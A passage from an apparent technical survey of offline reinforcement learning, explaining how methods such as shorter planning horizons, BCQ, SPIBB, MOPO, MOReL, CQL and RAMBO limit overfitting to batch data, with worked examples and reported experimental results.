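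The proof of the second point works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal for some dynamics when γ = 0.5. We can change the dynamics so that on each step the state stays the same with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. With γ = 0.9, every policy's value in the slow environment is five times its value in the original environment with γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

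If the batch contains n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ Rmax · [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2 · Rmax/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of policies in the set. The first term is the most value that can lie beyond the shorter horizon. The second bounds the harm from errors in the estimated dynamics. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the best γ rises towards γ_eval.

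Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states, the average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and γ_eval was 0.99. For each problem they generated 1,000 batches of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, each 10 steps long, with random starting states and random actions. They then estimated the dynamics by counting, planned with 11 values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured the real loss.

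The loss fell as γ rose from 0, reached a minimum and then increased. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the number of trajectories, so the best planning horizon was only two or three steps in a task with an effective horizon of 100. In a similar test with known rewards, the value on the estimated dynamics kept improving up to γ = 0.99, while the real value peaked at a lower γ and then declined.

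The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but computation was limited. Jiang and colleagues used UCT, an algorithm that plans by sampling possible futures from the current state, on a standard planning task. The best depth for the sampled futures was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Prior knowledge can also replace data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with random problems and mixed the average dynamics of a family of related problems into the estimate. Giving this accurate prior more weight reduced the loss and lengthened the best horizon.

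### How much the bound explains

The bound predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its first term alone is 90, out of a maximum of 100. Arumugam and colleagues evaluated the bound for random problems of the same kind and found that the full γ of 0.99 is best only above about 900,000 samples of every action in every state. Even with that many samples, the bound on the loss is about 46 at 95% confidence. (They also report that γ = 0 is best below 50,000 samples, but the formula as printed already gives a slightly lower bound for an intermediate γ at a few hundred.) The batches in the experiment had only 2.5 to 25 samples per action and state, and an intermediate γ was already best.

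The number of policies also affects the bound less than the theorem suggests. In a problem with 10 states, going from 1 policy to all 1,024 increases the square root by about 43%, whereas going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the factor in front of it 100 times larger. Most of the predicted benefit of a short horizon therefore comes from errors accumulating over fewer steps, at least in problems this small.

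Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, improve on the bound by taking the structure of the problem into account. They build on an earlier result that uses two quantities. One is κ, the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal for γ. The other is d, the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state. The loss from the shorter horizon, with accurate dynamics, is then at most

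d · κ · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval) · (1 − γ_eval · (1 − d))]

If actions do not affect the next state, d is 0 and planning one step ahead loses nothing. If d = 0.1 and κ = 1, the bound for γ = 0.9 is 8.3 instead of 90. Lefebvre and Durand tighten this bound by measuring d only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose differently, and they bound the harm from estimated dynamics in a similar way. Their combined bound was tighter than that of Jiang and colleagues in at least 80% of the random problems they sampled. Calculating it requires the true dynamics, so it can indicate which problems suit a short horizon but cannot be used to set γ from a batch.

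Planning with a lower discount factor suits the random problems because each action leads to a random state among half of those in the environment, so the first choice hardly matters after a few steps. In the cart problem, however, a policy may let the cart drift to the end of the track over 240 steps. Planning with γ = 0.9 gives that outcome a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so it has almost no effect on the plan, however accurate the model is.

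Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons become more attractive when a policy cannot see the full state. They merged the states of 10,000 random 10-state problems into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. As they did, the discount factor above which the best policy stopped changing tended to fall, and with a single observation γ = 0 was enough. In a test on *Cart Pole* with noisy sensors, a shorter horizon could do better than the usual γ of 0.98 when the noise was moderate. Without noise the longest horizon was best, and with heavy noise nothing worked. The algorithm in that test could interact with the cart while learning, so the result bears only indirectly on batch learning.

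### Randomised policies and smaller networks

Arumugam and colleagues propose a second restriction, which is to search only among policies that take a random action some of the time. With probability 1 − ε such a policy takes its preferred action, and with probability ε it picks one of all the actions at random. The planner has to allow for these random actions at every future step, so the update becomes

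Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [(1 − ε) · max Q(s′, a′) + ε · average Q(s′, a′)]

A plan that depends on a long, exact sequence of actions now has a lower value, because a random action will probably interrupt it. This makes it harder to fit a policy to the details of a faulty model.

The restriction gives up at most

Rmax · ε / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ(1 − ε))]

compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about 50 out of 100. It is nearly the same as Lobel and Parr's bound for a 1% error in the transitions, and for the same reason, since in the worst case a single random action ends all future reward. On random problems of the kind Jiang and colleagues used, the cost was much smaller. An intermediate ε gave the lowest loss, and the best ε fell as the data grew. The curves were almost mirror images of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest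 that random actions may work by shortening the horizon, because they make distant states harder to predict and so less important to the plan.

They tested a third restriction, the size of the policy network, on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a policy fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. They first collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps and trained a small neural network to predict the dynamics. Then they trained policies entirely in this learned model, using networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and averaged the results over 40 runs. Performance in the model kept improving as the policies got larger, but performance in Lunar Lander itself declined once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units.

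The batch contained up to 8 million steps, so a shortage of data is not the obvious explanation. The dynamics model had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and some of its errors were probably systematic. If so, the smaller policy class reduced simulator exploitation in this experiment. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the number of units is a crude measure of what a network can learn.

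Neither a shorter horizon nor random actions would have helped with the firm pushes. The estimated chance of a fall is 2% for gentle pushes and 0% for firm ones, so firm pushes look better for every γ above 0 and every ε below 1. These restrictions apply equally to all actions, however many times each appears in the batch.

### Smaller state representations

A policy can also overfit because it distinguishes too many situations. This happens easily when it cannot observe the full state and has to rely on a history of observations. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, split the expected loss into two parts:

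- **Asymptotic bias** is the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the policy that the method would learn from unlimited data.
- **Overfitting** is the further value lost, on average, because the batch is finite.

The two parts add up exactly to the loss, whereas Arumugam and colleagues' decomposition gives an upper limit. (This "overfitting" is a loss of real value. It differs from the gap between estimated and real return.)

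Suppose that the recordings of the cart omit the velocities. A policy that uses only the latest observation then has an asymptotic bias, which no amount of data will remove. Adding the previous observation lets the policy estimate the velocities, but it also multiplies the number of situations. With 5 possible observations and 2 actions, the numbers are:

| History | Situations | Possible policies |
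|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 5 | 32 |
| One earlier observation and action | 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Two earlier observations and actions | 500 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

François-Lavet and colleagues bound the overfitting with a formula like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which the number of possible policies appears inside a logarithm. The bias depends on how much the shortened history distorts the probabilities of the hidden states. If these probabilities are off by at most ε in total, the bias is at most 2 · ε · Rmax/(1−γ)³.

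François-Lavet and colleagues tested the three history lengths in the table on 50 random problems, with batches of between 2 and 5,000 trajectories. The shortest history gave the best policies when there were few trajectories, and longer ones became better as the number grew. Replacing the table of counts with a neural network reduced overfitting in small batches with no noticeable loss in large ones, although long histories still overfitted more. They therefore warn against judging a network by its number of parameters, since large networks often generalise well. Lowering the discount factor also helped in small batches, but less than shortening the history.

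The same trade-off appeared in a simulated household with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage. Every hour, the policy chose whether to make hydrogen, use it or do neither, based on the battery level and recent electricity production and consumption. The production figures came from a real home in Belgium. To make the data less varied without changing the seasons, François-Lavet and colleagues repeated a few days from each season in place of the others. On an unseen year, policies that used short histories did better when the data were repetitive, and policies that used longer histories did better when the data were varied.

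### Staying near the behaviour policy

A restriction can take coverage into account by favouring actions that the behaviour policy took. Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) to do this. In its simplest form, BCQ is tabular Q-learning, except that the maximum runs only over actions that the batch contains for the next state, so the values of untried actions never enter the updates.

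In a deterministic environment, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any state in the batch, that policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. The guarantee requires that every next state in the batch also appear as the start of some transition, unless the episode terminated there. Complete episodes meet this condition, but truncated recordings may not.

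With continuous states and actions, exact matches are rare, so BCQ generates actions similar to the recorded ones. It repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a set of transitions from the batch and use them to train a generative network that, given a state, produces actions like those in the data.
2. For each next state, generate n candidate actions.
3. Adjust each candidate with a second network, which may change it by at most Φ and learns to make changes that raise the Q-value.
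4. Score the candidates with two Q-networks, giving more weight to the lower of the two estimates, and use the highest score in the target.
5. Update the Q-networks towards the target, and update the adjusting network.

The finished policy also chooses actions by generating, adjusting and scoring candidates. The number of candidates, n, and the limit on adjustments, Φ, determine how strict the restriction is. BCQ imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and adjustments are unlimited.

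Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three kinds of batch on which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth that mixed an expert's actions with a lot of noise, including 30% completely random actions. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four. It used the same settings throughout, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on the pure expert data but poorly on the noisy data.

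In a random environment, one recorded transition is not enough to trust an action. The table version of BCQ would still choose the firm pushes, because the batch contains four of them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead counts how often the batch contains each action in each state. Its method, SPIBB, assumes that the behaviour policy, called the baseline, is known. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline.) If the batch contains an action fewer than N∧ times in some state, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can give the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

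Suppose the baseline chose firm pushes in 4 of 104 cases, as in the batch, and N∧ is 10. Firm pushes then keep their probability of 3.8%, and gentle pushes receive the rest. The new policy is the same as the baseline and has a real return of 30.4. This is no improvement, but it is much better than the 9.2 from certainty equivalence.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

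4 · Vmax/(1−γ) · √((2/N∧) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

where Vmax is the largest possible return. The advantage over earlier guarantees is that N∧ is a setting the user chooses, so one rarely tried action does not spoil the bound for the whole problem. Still, for a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95 and N∧ = 10, the first term is more than a hundred times the largest possible return. The evidence for small values of N∧ is experimental. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), found that 10 offered the best compromise in its tests.

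Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 batches for each setting, trained a policy on each batch, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. SPIBB did better than the existing methods on both. They also tried a looser version, which can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If one of the four firm pushes had ended in a fall, this version would have dropped firm pushes and reached a return of 33.6. The looser version has no safety guarantee, but it was even safer than the original in the experiments. Both versions need the baseline's probabilities, which someone would first have to estimate in a setting such as a hospital.

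### An adjustable distance to the data

*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) describes MOOSE, a policy search algorithm that, unlike BCQ and SPIBB, doesn't learn Q-values. MOOSE trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the batch, simulates rollouts from recorded states, and adjusts the policy directly to increase the total predicted reward. It doesn't estimate the value of what happens after the last step, so the edge-of-reach problem cannot arise, but the policy is optimized only for rewards within the rollout.

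To keep the policy near the data, MOOSE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on recorded states and actions, it reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The algorithm subtracts the reconstruction error from the simulated reward at each step, with a weight that the user sets. This discourages unfamiliar states and actions, but the policy does not have to copy the most common action.

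The main test was the Industrial Benchmark, which simulates features of turbine control such as delayed rewards and complex noise. It used 16 batches of 100,000 transitions, from behaviour policies of different quality and with different shares of random actions. The comparison used the 10th percentile of performance among policies from the last stage of training, because nobody can reliably identify the better ones without real trials. MOOSE beat BCQ and two similar methods on 14 of the 16 batches. With a bad behaviour policy and 20% random actions, it scored −126, compared with −180 for the best of the others. With a well-optimised behaviour policy, the differences from BCQ were usually small.

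The weight on staying near the data is hard to set without real trials. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore leave the choice until after training. Their algorithm, LION, trains a single policy that receives the weight λ as an extra input. At each step of a simulated rollout, the policy earns

λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared distance from the behaviour policy's action)

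where a separate network, trained on the recorded actions, stands in for the behaviour policy. With λ = 0 the policy only imitates, and with λ = 1 it only seeks reward. Training draws λ at random, mostly close to 0 or 1, because the extremes are harder to learn than the values between them. An extra term makes the policy match the recorded actions when λ = 0. Without it, small deviations could lead the simulated rollouts into states that the batch does not contain, where the imitation would no longer be reliable.

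In a simple example, a point moves in a plane. The behaviour policy always went to one of two places, but the highest reward was at a third. As λ increased, the learned policy first favoured the better of the two places and then shifted towards the third. At λ = 1 it reached the highest reward, because 1,000 recorded steps were enough to learn an accurate model of such a simple environment.

Swazinna and colleagues suggest that an operator start at λ = 0, check that the familiar behaviour appears, and raise λ in small steps until performance stops improving. This tests policies in the real environment, so it suits systems in which a slightly worse policy does little damage and can be noticed quickly. A later paper, *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023), is about adjusting λ automatically.

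### Good policies outside the class

Every restriction can exclude a policy that would have been better. Suppose that firm pushes are in fact excellent and drop the pole only 0.5% of the time. The batch of 100 gentle pushes with 2 falls and 4 firm ones with none could easily be the same, but the real returns would be different:

| Method | If firm pushes fail 10% of the time | If they fail 0.5% of the time |
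|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 9.2 | 66.9 |
| SPIBB with N∧ = 10 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Always push gently | 33.6 | 33.6 |

SPIBB loses about half of the possible return in the second case. Four firm pushes are too few to tell which case is real, because the probability that none of them causes a fall is 66% in the first case and 98% in the second. Choosing SPIBB here means judging that a bad policy would be worse than a missed improvement. That judgement is easier to defend when the behaviour policy is a skilled operator than when it is random. Methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) involve the same trade-off, but less strictly, because they lower the values of unfamiliar actions instead of excluding them.

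More real data reduce the conflict. If the batch contained 40 firm pushes, they would pass the threshold and SPIBB could choose them, but it would do so only if none of them ended in a fall, which has a probability of 1.5% in the first case and 82% in the second. A threshold on counts therefore relaxes the restriction automatically, one action and state at a time, as real experience accumulates. The planning discount factor, the share of random actions, the size of the network and the length of the history apply to the whole problem, and someone has to choose them again for each batch. Simulated transitions should not count towards any of these choices, because they add no real experience.

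## Pessimism about what the data do not support

SPIBB keeps the baseline policy's probabilities for rarely tried actions. Pessimistic methods let the policy choose any action, but lower the estimated reward or value of actions that the data support poorly. They then look for the policy with the highest estimated return after this reduction. If that estimate is a lower bound on the real return, the chosen policy will perform at least as well as estimated, and a policy gains nothing by moving toward states with no data.

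### Gentle and firm pushes again

The batch with 100 gentle pushes and 2 falls, and 4 firm pushes and no falls, shows how this works. For each kind of push, take the highest fall rate that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence. This is the rate at which so few falls would still happen 5% of the time. It is 6.2% for gentle pushes. For firm pushes it is 53%, because even at that rate four in a row would go well 5% of the time. Putting these rates into the formula for the return gives:

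| Policy | Ordinary estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push gently | 33.6 | 14.1 | 33.6 |
| Always push firmly | 100 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

Firm pushes have the higher ordinary estimate, but gentle pushes have the higher pessimistic one. The pessimistic estimate for gentle pushes is far too low, but this does no harm here because pessimism lowers the estimate for firm pushes much more. If it had lowered both by the same amount, firm pushes would still have the higher estimate.

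Firm pushes can still rank above gentle ones if the data support them, and about 48 in a row without a fall would be enough. The probability of such a run is 0.6% if the true failure rate of firm pushes is 10%, and 79% if it is 0.5%.

### Covering one good policy is enough

A short argument shows why this works in general. Let c be the policy with the highest lowered estimate, let b be any other policy, and let Γ be the penalty. Suppose that no policy's estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Then

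value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − Γ(c) ≥ estimate(b) − Γ(b) ≥ value(b) − 2Γ(b)

The first and last steps hold because the penalties are at least as large as the errors, and the middle one holds because c has the highest lowered estimate. The chosen policy therefore loses at most 2Γ(b) compared with b. This bound depends only on b's penalty, whereas Arumugam and colleagues' bound for ordinary estimates depends on the largest value error in the whole class.

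Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the corresponding result for tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step h it calculates

Q(s, a) = (estimated reward + estimated value of the next state) − Γₕ(s, a)

cuts the result off at the lowest and highest possible returns, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. If the penalties cover the errors of these estimates in every state, for every action and at every step, then

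loss ≤ 2 · Σ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the sum runs over the H steps and the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit in the real environment. The batch therefore has to cover only what one good policy does. Concentrability, the assumption behind the results on trajectories and separate transitions, required it to cover every policy. Recordings of a nearly perfect operator can meet the weaker condition even if the pole never leans far in any of them.

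The penalty has a simple form when the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. If each feature identifies one state-action pair, the penalty is β/√(n+1), where n is the number of times the batch contains that pair. The penalty for firm pushes is then about 4.5 times that for gentle ones. When the batch covers the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

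The result holds even if the behaviour policy changes during data collection, including in response to earlier results. It assumes that the data come from the environment in question, and that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. Hospital records can violate the second assumption. If physicians gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked strong, and that impression isn't recorded, the treatment will seem better than it is. A count-based penalty would not help, because the batch may contain the treatment thousands of times.

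The other requirement is that the penalty be at least as large as the error. Jin and colleagues can prove this for their linear setting, but designers working with large neural networks have had to use substitutes for such a penalty.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) is the batch version of MBPO with a penalty on the simulated reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the model's predicted reward r̂ with

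r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. Because the penalty is part of the reward, bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, so a policy also loses value by heading towards an uncertain region.

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return if u is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions and λ = γ · Rmax/(1−γ). The learned policy is then worse than any other policy by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u that the other policy would accumulate in the model. Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee. But with γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point reduces the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum for a step. The penalty is this large because it assumes the worst case of the simulation lemma at every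 step.

In practice, Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in MBPO's ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

It can fail in both directions. If the environment tosses a coin, a good model predicts a large standard deviation however many tosses it has seen, and MOPO penalises a transition that the model has right. Far from the data, a network may predict a small standard deviation simply because no training example ever corrected it. (Even a perfect measure of model error would leave the edge-of-reach problem, because the penalty disappears when the model is accurate.)

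Results on the D4RL benchmark were mixed. On the Hopper batch from a policy's training history, the penalty raised the average score from 49.8 to 67.5. On the Hopper medium-expert batch, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while plain imitation of the recorded actions reached 111.9. Scores varied a lot between training runs, but not enough to explain the gap between the penalized method and imitation.

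In a second test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4,017, the same method without the penalty reached 2,971, and the best of the methods that stay close to the recorded actions reached 1,070. So a pessimistic policy can go well beyond the recorded behaviour if the model is accurate there and its uncertainty estimate is low.

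### Ending the rollout in unknown territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a sharp line instead. They divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown ones, and change the model as follows:

- After an unknown action, the next state is always HALT, an extra state that the policy can never leave.
- Every step in HALT earns −κ. All other rewards stay the same.

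To decide what is unknown, MOReL trains four networks from different random starting weights and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement between the networks exceeds a threshold that the user sets, the method treats the action as unknown. Disagreement handles the coin toss better than MOPO's measure, since networks trained on many tosses will agree on the average result. But networks of the same form, trained on the same data, can also agree on a wrong answer, as several straight lines fitted to the same curve would. A single hand-built simulator provides no such warning, because there are no other predictions to compare with its own.

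Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the altered model cannot exceed its real return by more than the model's errors in the known region allow. It can be much lower, by up to an additional

2 · Rmax/(1−γ) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the policy would first take an unknown action in reality. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy that does so after 10 steps may lose up to 181 in the estimate, out of a range of 200. For one that does so after 240 steps, like the cart that drifts to the end of the track, the figure is 18. Some loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which every offline algorithm loses return in proportion to how often the best policy visits combinations that are missing from the batch.

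In the experiments, planning in the learned model without HALT worked well at first, but on three of the four simulated robots performance could then drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests simulator exploitation. With HALT, learning was much steadier, and the return in the altered model never exceeded the real return by much. Coverage still mattered a great deal. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the real return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one.

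Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty like MOPO's lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to states the data cover, whereas MOReL's HALT state does not. MOPO still did not beat MOReL's score of 108.7 on the Hopper medium-expert batch. The two methods also train the policy differently, so this comparison is weak evidence about the penalties alone. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework for freely combining such components.

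The effect of HALT also depends on its reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with the same structure but a reward of 0 in the absorbing state. This is pessimistic if the policy would otherwise have earned positive rewards, but if the rewards are negative, it makes regions the data do not support attractive, as false endings do.

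### Lowering the values of unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no dynamics model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual objective, so that the algorithm minimises

α · (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high current estimates. The first term pushes those estimates down and pushes the values of recorded actions up. With a table of values, the result of one update is

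Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

where β(a | s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. An action loses value if μ selects it more often than the behaviour policy did, and gains value if μ selects it less often.

In the most common version, μ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). For the batch of pushes and α = 1, the estimates settle at 36.9 for gentle pushes and 35.0 for firm ones, so the policy pushes gently. With α below about 0.055, it would still push firmly. The estimate for gentle pushes is higher than the 33.6 they earn because the extra term raises the values of common actions.

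Kumar and colleagues prove that the average Q-value over a policy's own actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value, if μ is that policy and α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. They do not claim this for every individual Q-value. Leaving out the term that raises the values of recorded actions gives a lower bound for each action separately, but a looser one. Both theorems assume that the batch contains every action at least once in each of its states. For an action that the operator never took, protection against overestimation depends on how the neural network generalises.

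CQL measures uncertainty by the ratio μ/β, which reflects how unusual an action is, not how much is known about it. If the batch were a thousand times larger, with 4,000 firm pushes among 104,000 actions, the fall rate for firm pushes would be known very accurately, but the penalty would not change unless α did. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for the guarantee shrinks as the data grow, so someone has to lower it.

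CQL also applies its penalty only in recorded states. The trained policy may reach other states, and Kumar and colleagues say their method does not rule this out. When a recording is cut short, the update uses the value of its last state, but the penalty affects that value only through similar states elsewhere in the batch.

### Training the model against the policy

Each of these methods needs some measure of what is unfamiliar. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, argue that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, and propose to do without them. Their method, RAMBO, looks for the policy with the best return in the worst plausible model:

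maximise over policies ( minimise over plausible models ( return of the policy in the model ) )

A model is plausible if the squared total variation distance between its predictions and those of the best-fitting model, averaged over the batch, is at most ξ. This condition does not constrain predictions where there are no data, so the worst plausible model can be as bad as possible there.

Suppose ξ = 0.01 in the pushing example. Firm pushes make up only 3.8% of the batch, so a plausible model can raise their fall rate from 0 to 51%, which gives a return of 1.9. A plausible model can raise the fall rate for gentle pushes only from 2% to 12%, which gives a return of 7.6. The policy therefore pushes gently, although nobody has calculated an uncertainty for either kind of push.

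Searching through all plausible models is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between improving the policy in the current model and changing the model to make worse-than-expected outcomes more likely. An outcome is worse than expected if its reward plus the discounted value of the next state is below the Q-value of the action. The model update also includes a term that keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions.

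The theory behind this, from earlier work by other researchers, again compares the learned policy with any policy that the batch covers. It assumes that the algorithm can represent the real dynamics. If none of its models includes wheel slip, the worst-case model will not include it either.

Plausibility is defined by an average, so, as with average prediction error, a model can be completely wrong in a small region and still count as plausible. This may happen even if the batch contains enough data to learn that region's dynamics, and RAMBO will then avoid the region unnecessarily. The practical algorithm also uses the learned Q-function to decide which outcomes are bad. If those values are wrong, it makes the wrong outcomes more likely.

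### When the penalty is too strong

All four methods have a setting for the strength or reach of the pessimism: λ in MOPO, the threshold in MOReL, α in CQL and ξ in RAMBO. If the pessimism is too strong, the policy misses better actions, as SPIBB did when firm pushes failed only 0.5% of the time. A policy based on the pessimistic estimates above also chooses gentle pushes in that case and gives up half of the possible return.

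*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that methods that learn values only for recorded actions avoid extrapolation error completely, but seem too conservative when the batch does not contain the best actions, as is likely with large or continuous action spaces. The paper proposes allowing limited generalisation to nearby actions.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) tries to make CQL less pessimistic with targets that use several recorded steps before bootstrapping. This moves the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh report that the algorithm consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL and avoided much of the excessive pessimism. It probably helps less when recordings are short, because it depends on consecutive recorded steps.

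### Policies in new environments

So far, the policy has only had to work in the environment that produced the data. Offline methods do poorly when that environment changes. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compared them with imitation. According to the summary in *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), popular offline algorithms designed for single tasks did no better than copying the recorded actions. This is discouraging because the purpose of estimating values is to improve on the recorded behaviour.

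One possible explanation is that pessimism keeps a policy from doing anything unfamiliar, and everything in a new environment is somewhat unfamiliar. Several researchers have concluded that pessimism should be as mild as possible. Weltevrede and colleagues reply that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount.

Their main example is a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best torques, so the right policy is symmetric under rotation. The policy is trained with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and must then work in every other position.

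Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about a neural network trained to reproduce a given set of lowered Q-values. They assume that the network is infinitely wide, which makes it easier to analyse, and that the lowered values still rank a best action first in every training position.

The first theorem shows that if the values are the same in all four positions and the best action leads the others by a large enough margin, the network will very probably choose correctly in every new position, however much the values have been lowered. The second shows that in some problems, slightly pessimistic values that differ between the positions will almost certainly produce a policy that fails in new positions, while far more pessimistic values that are the same in all four produce a perfect one.

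The proof of the second theorem uses a very simple problem. An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the other two do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. Now lower the two idle actions by an amount η, unevenly:

| Training position | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
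| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.9 − η | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.9 − η | 0.9 − η |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − η |

The first action is still the best in every row, and no value is too high. But if we plot the second value against the third, the four rows form the corners of a square. A network that has learned the pattern as a rotation moves between corners along the circle through them, which extends beyond the sides of the square. At 45°, between two training positions, the third action therefore gets a value of about 0.9 + 0.21η. With η = 1, the pessimistic values at the training positions raise this to 1.11, which is an overestimate, so the policy does nothing forever and earns 0.

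The proofs have a gap. To show that the required margin does not depend on the amount of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues replace the magnitude of the lowered values with that of the true values. This works if the lowered values stay between zero and the true values. But lowering a value from 1 to −1,000 makes its magnitude a thousand times larger, and the theorems are about extreme pessimism. The conclusions may still be right, but for very negative values the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

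### The rotating arm

In the first experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learning agent with the shoulder in one position and copied its values to the other three. For symmetric pessimism, they subtracted the same amount from every action except the best one. For asymmetric pessimism, they lowered all of these actions by 0.01 and then changed the values of two of them from position to position, much as in the table above. They trained an ordinary finite network on each set of values and tested it with the shoulder at 100 other angles. The best possible return is about 1, and the results are averages over 50 runs:

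| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, training positions | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training positions | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Strong pessimism need not prevent generalisation. However, the symmetric version lowered the value of every action except the one already known to be best, and no batch algorithm has that knowledge. More pessimism therefore also widened the best action's margin over the others, which probably explains why the return rose from 0.76 to 0.99. Most margins stayed small in the asymmetric version, so the two columns for new positions differ in margin size as well as symmetry.

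The decline in the last column, from 0.76 to 0.68 as the pessimism grew from 0.01 to 1, is a fairer measure of the harm from asymmetry. The 0.23 in the last row is harder to interpret because that network had not even learned the training positions properly.

In a real batch, the amount of pessimism about a situation depends on how well the data cover it. If an operator recorded many episodes with the shoulder on one side and few on the other, the penalties will differ between the sides even though the task is the same on both. Weltevrede and colleagues propose correcting this with a consistency loss. During training, they rotate each recorded observation by a multiple of 90 degrees and add a term that penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and rotated versions. The usual alternative is data augmentation, which adds the rotated observations to the batch and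 trains as before.

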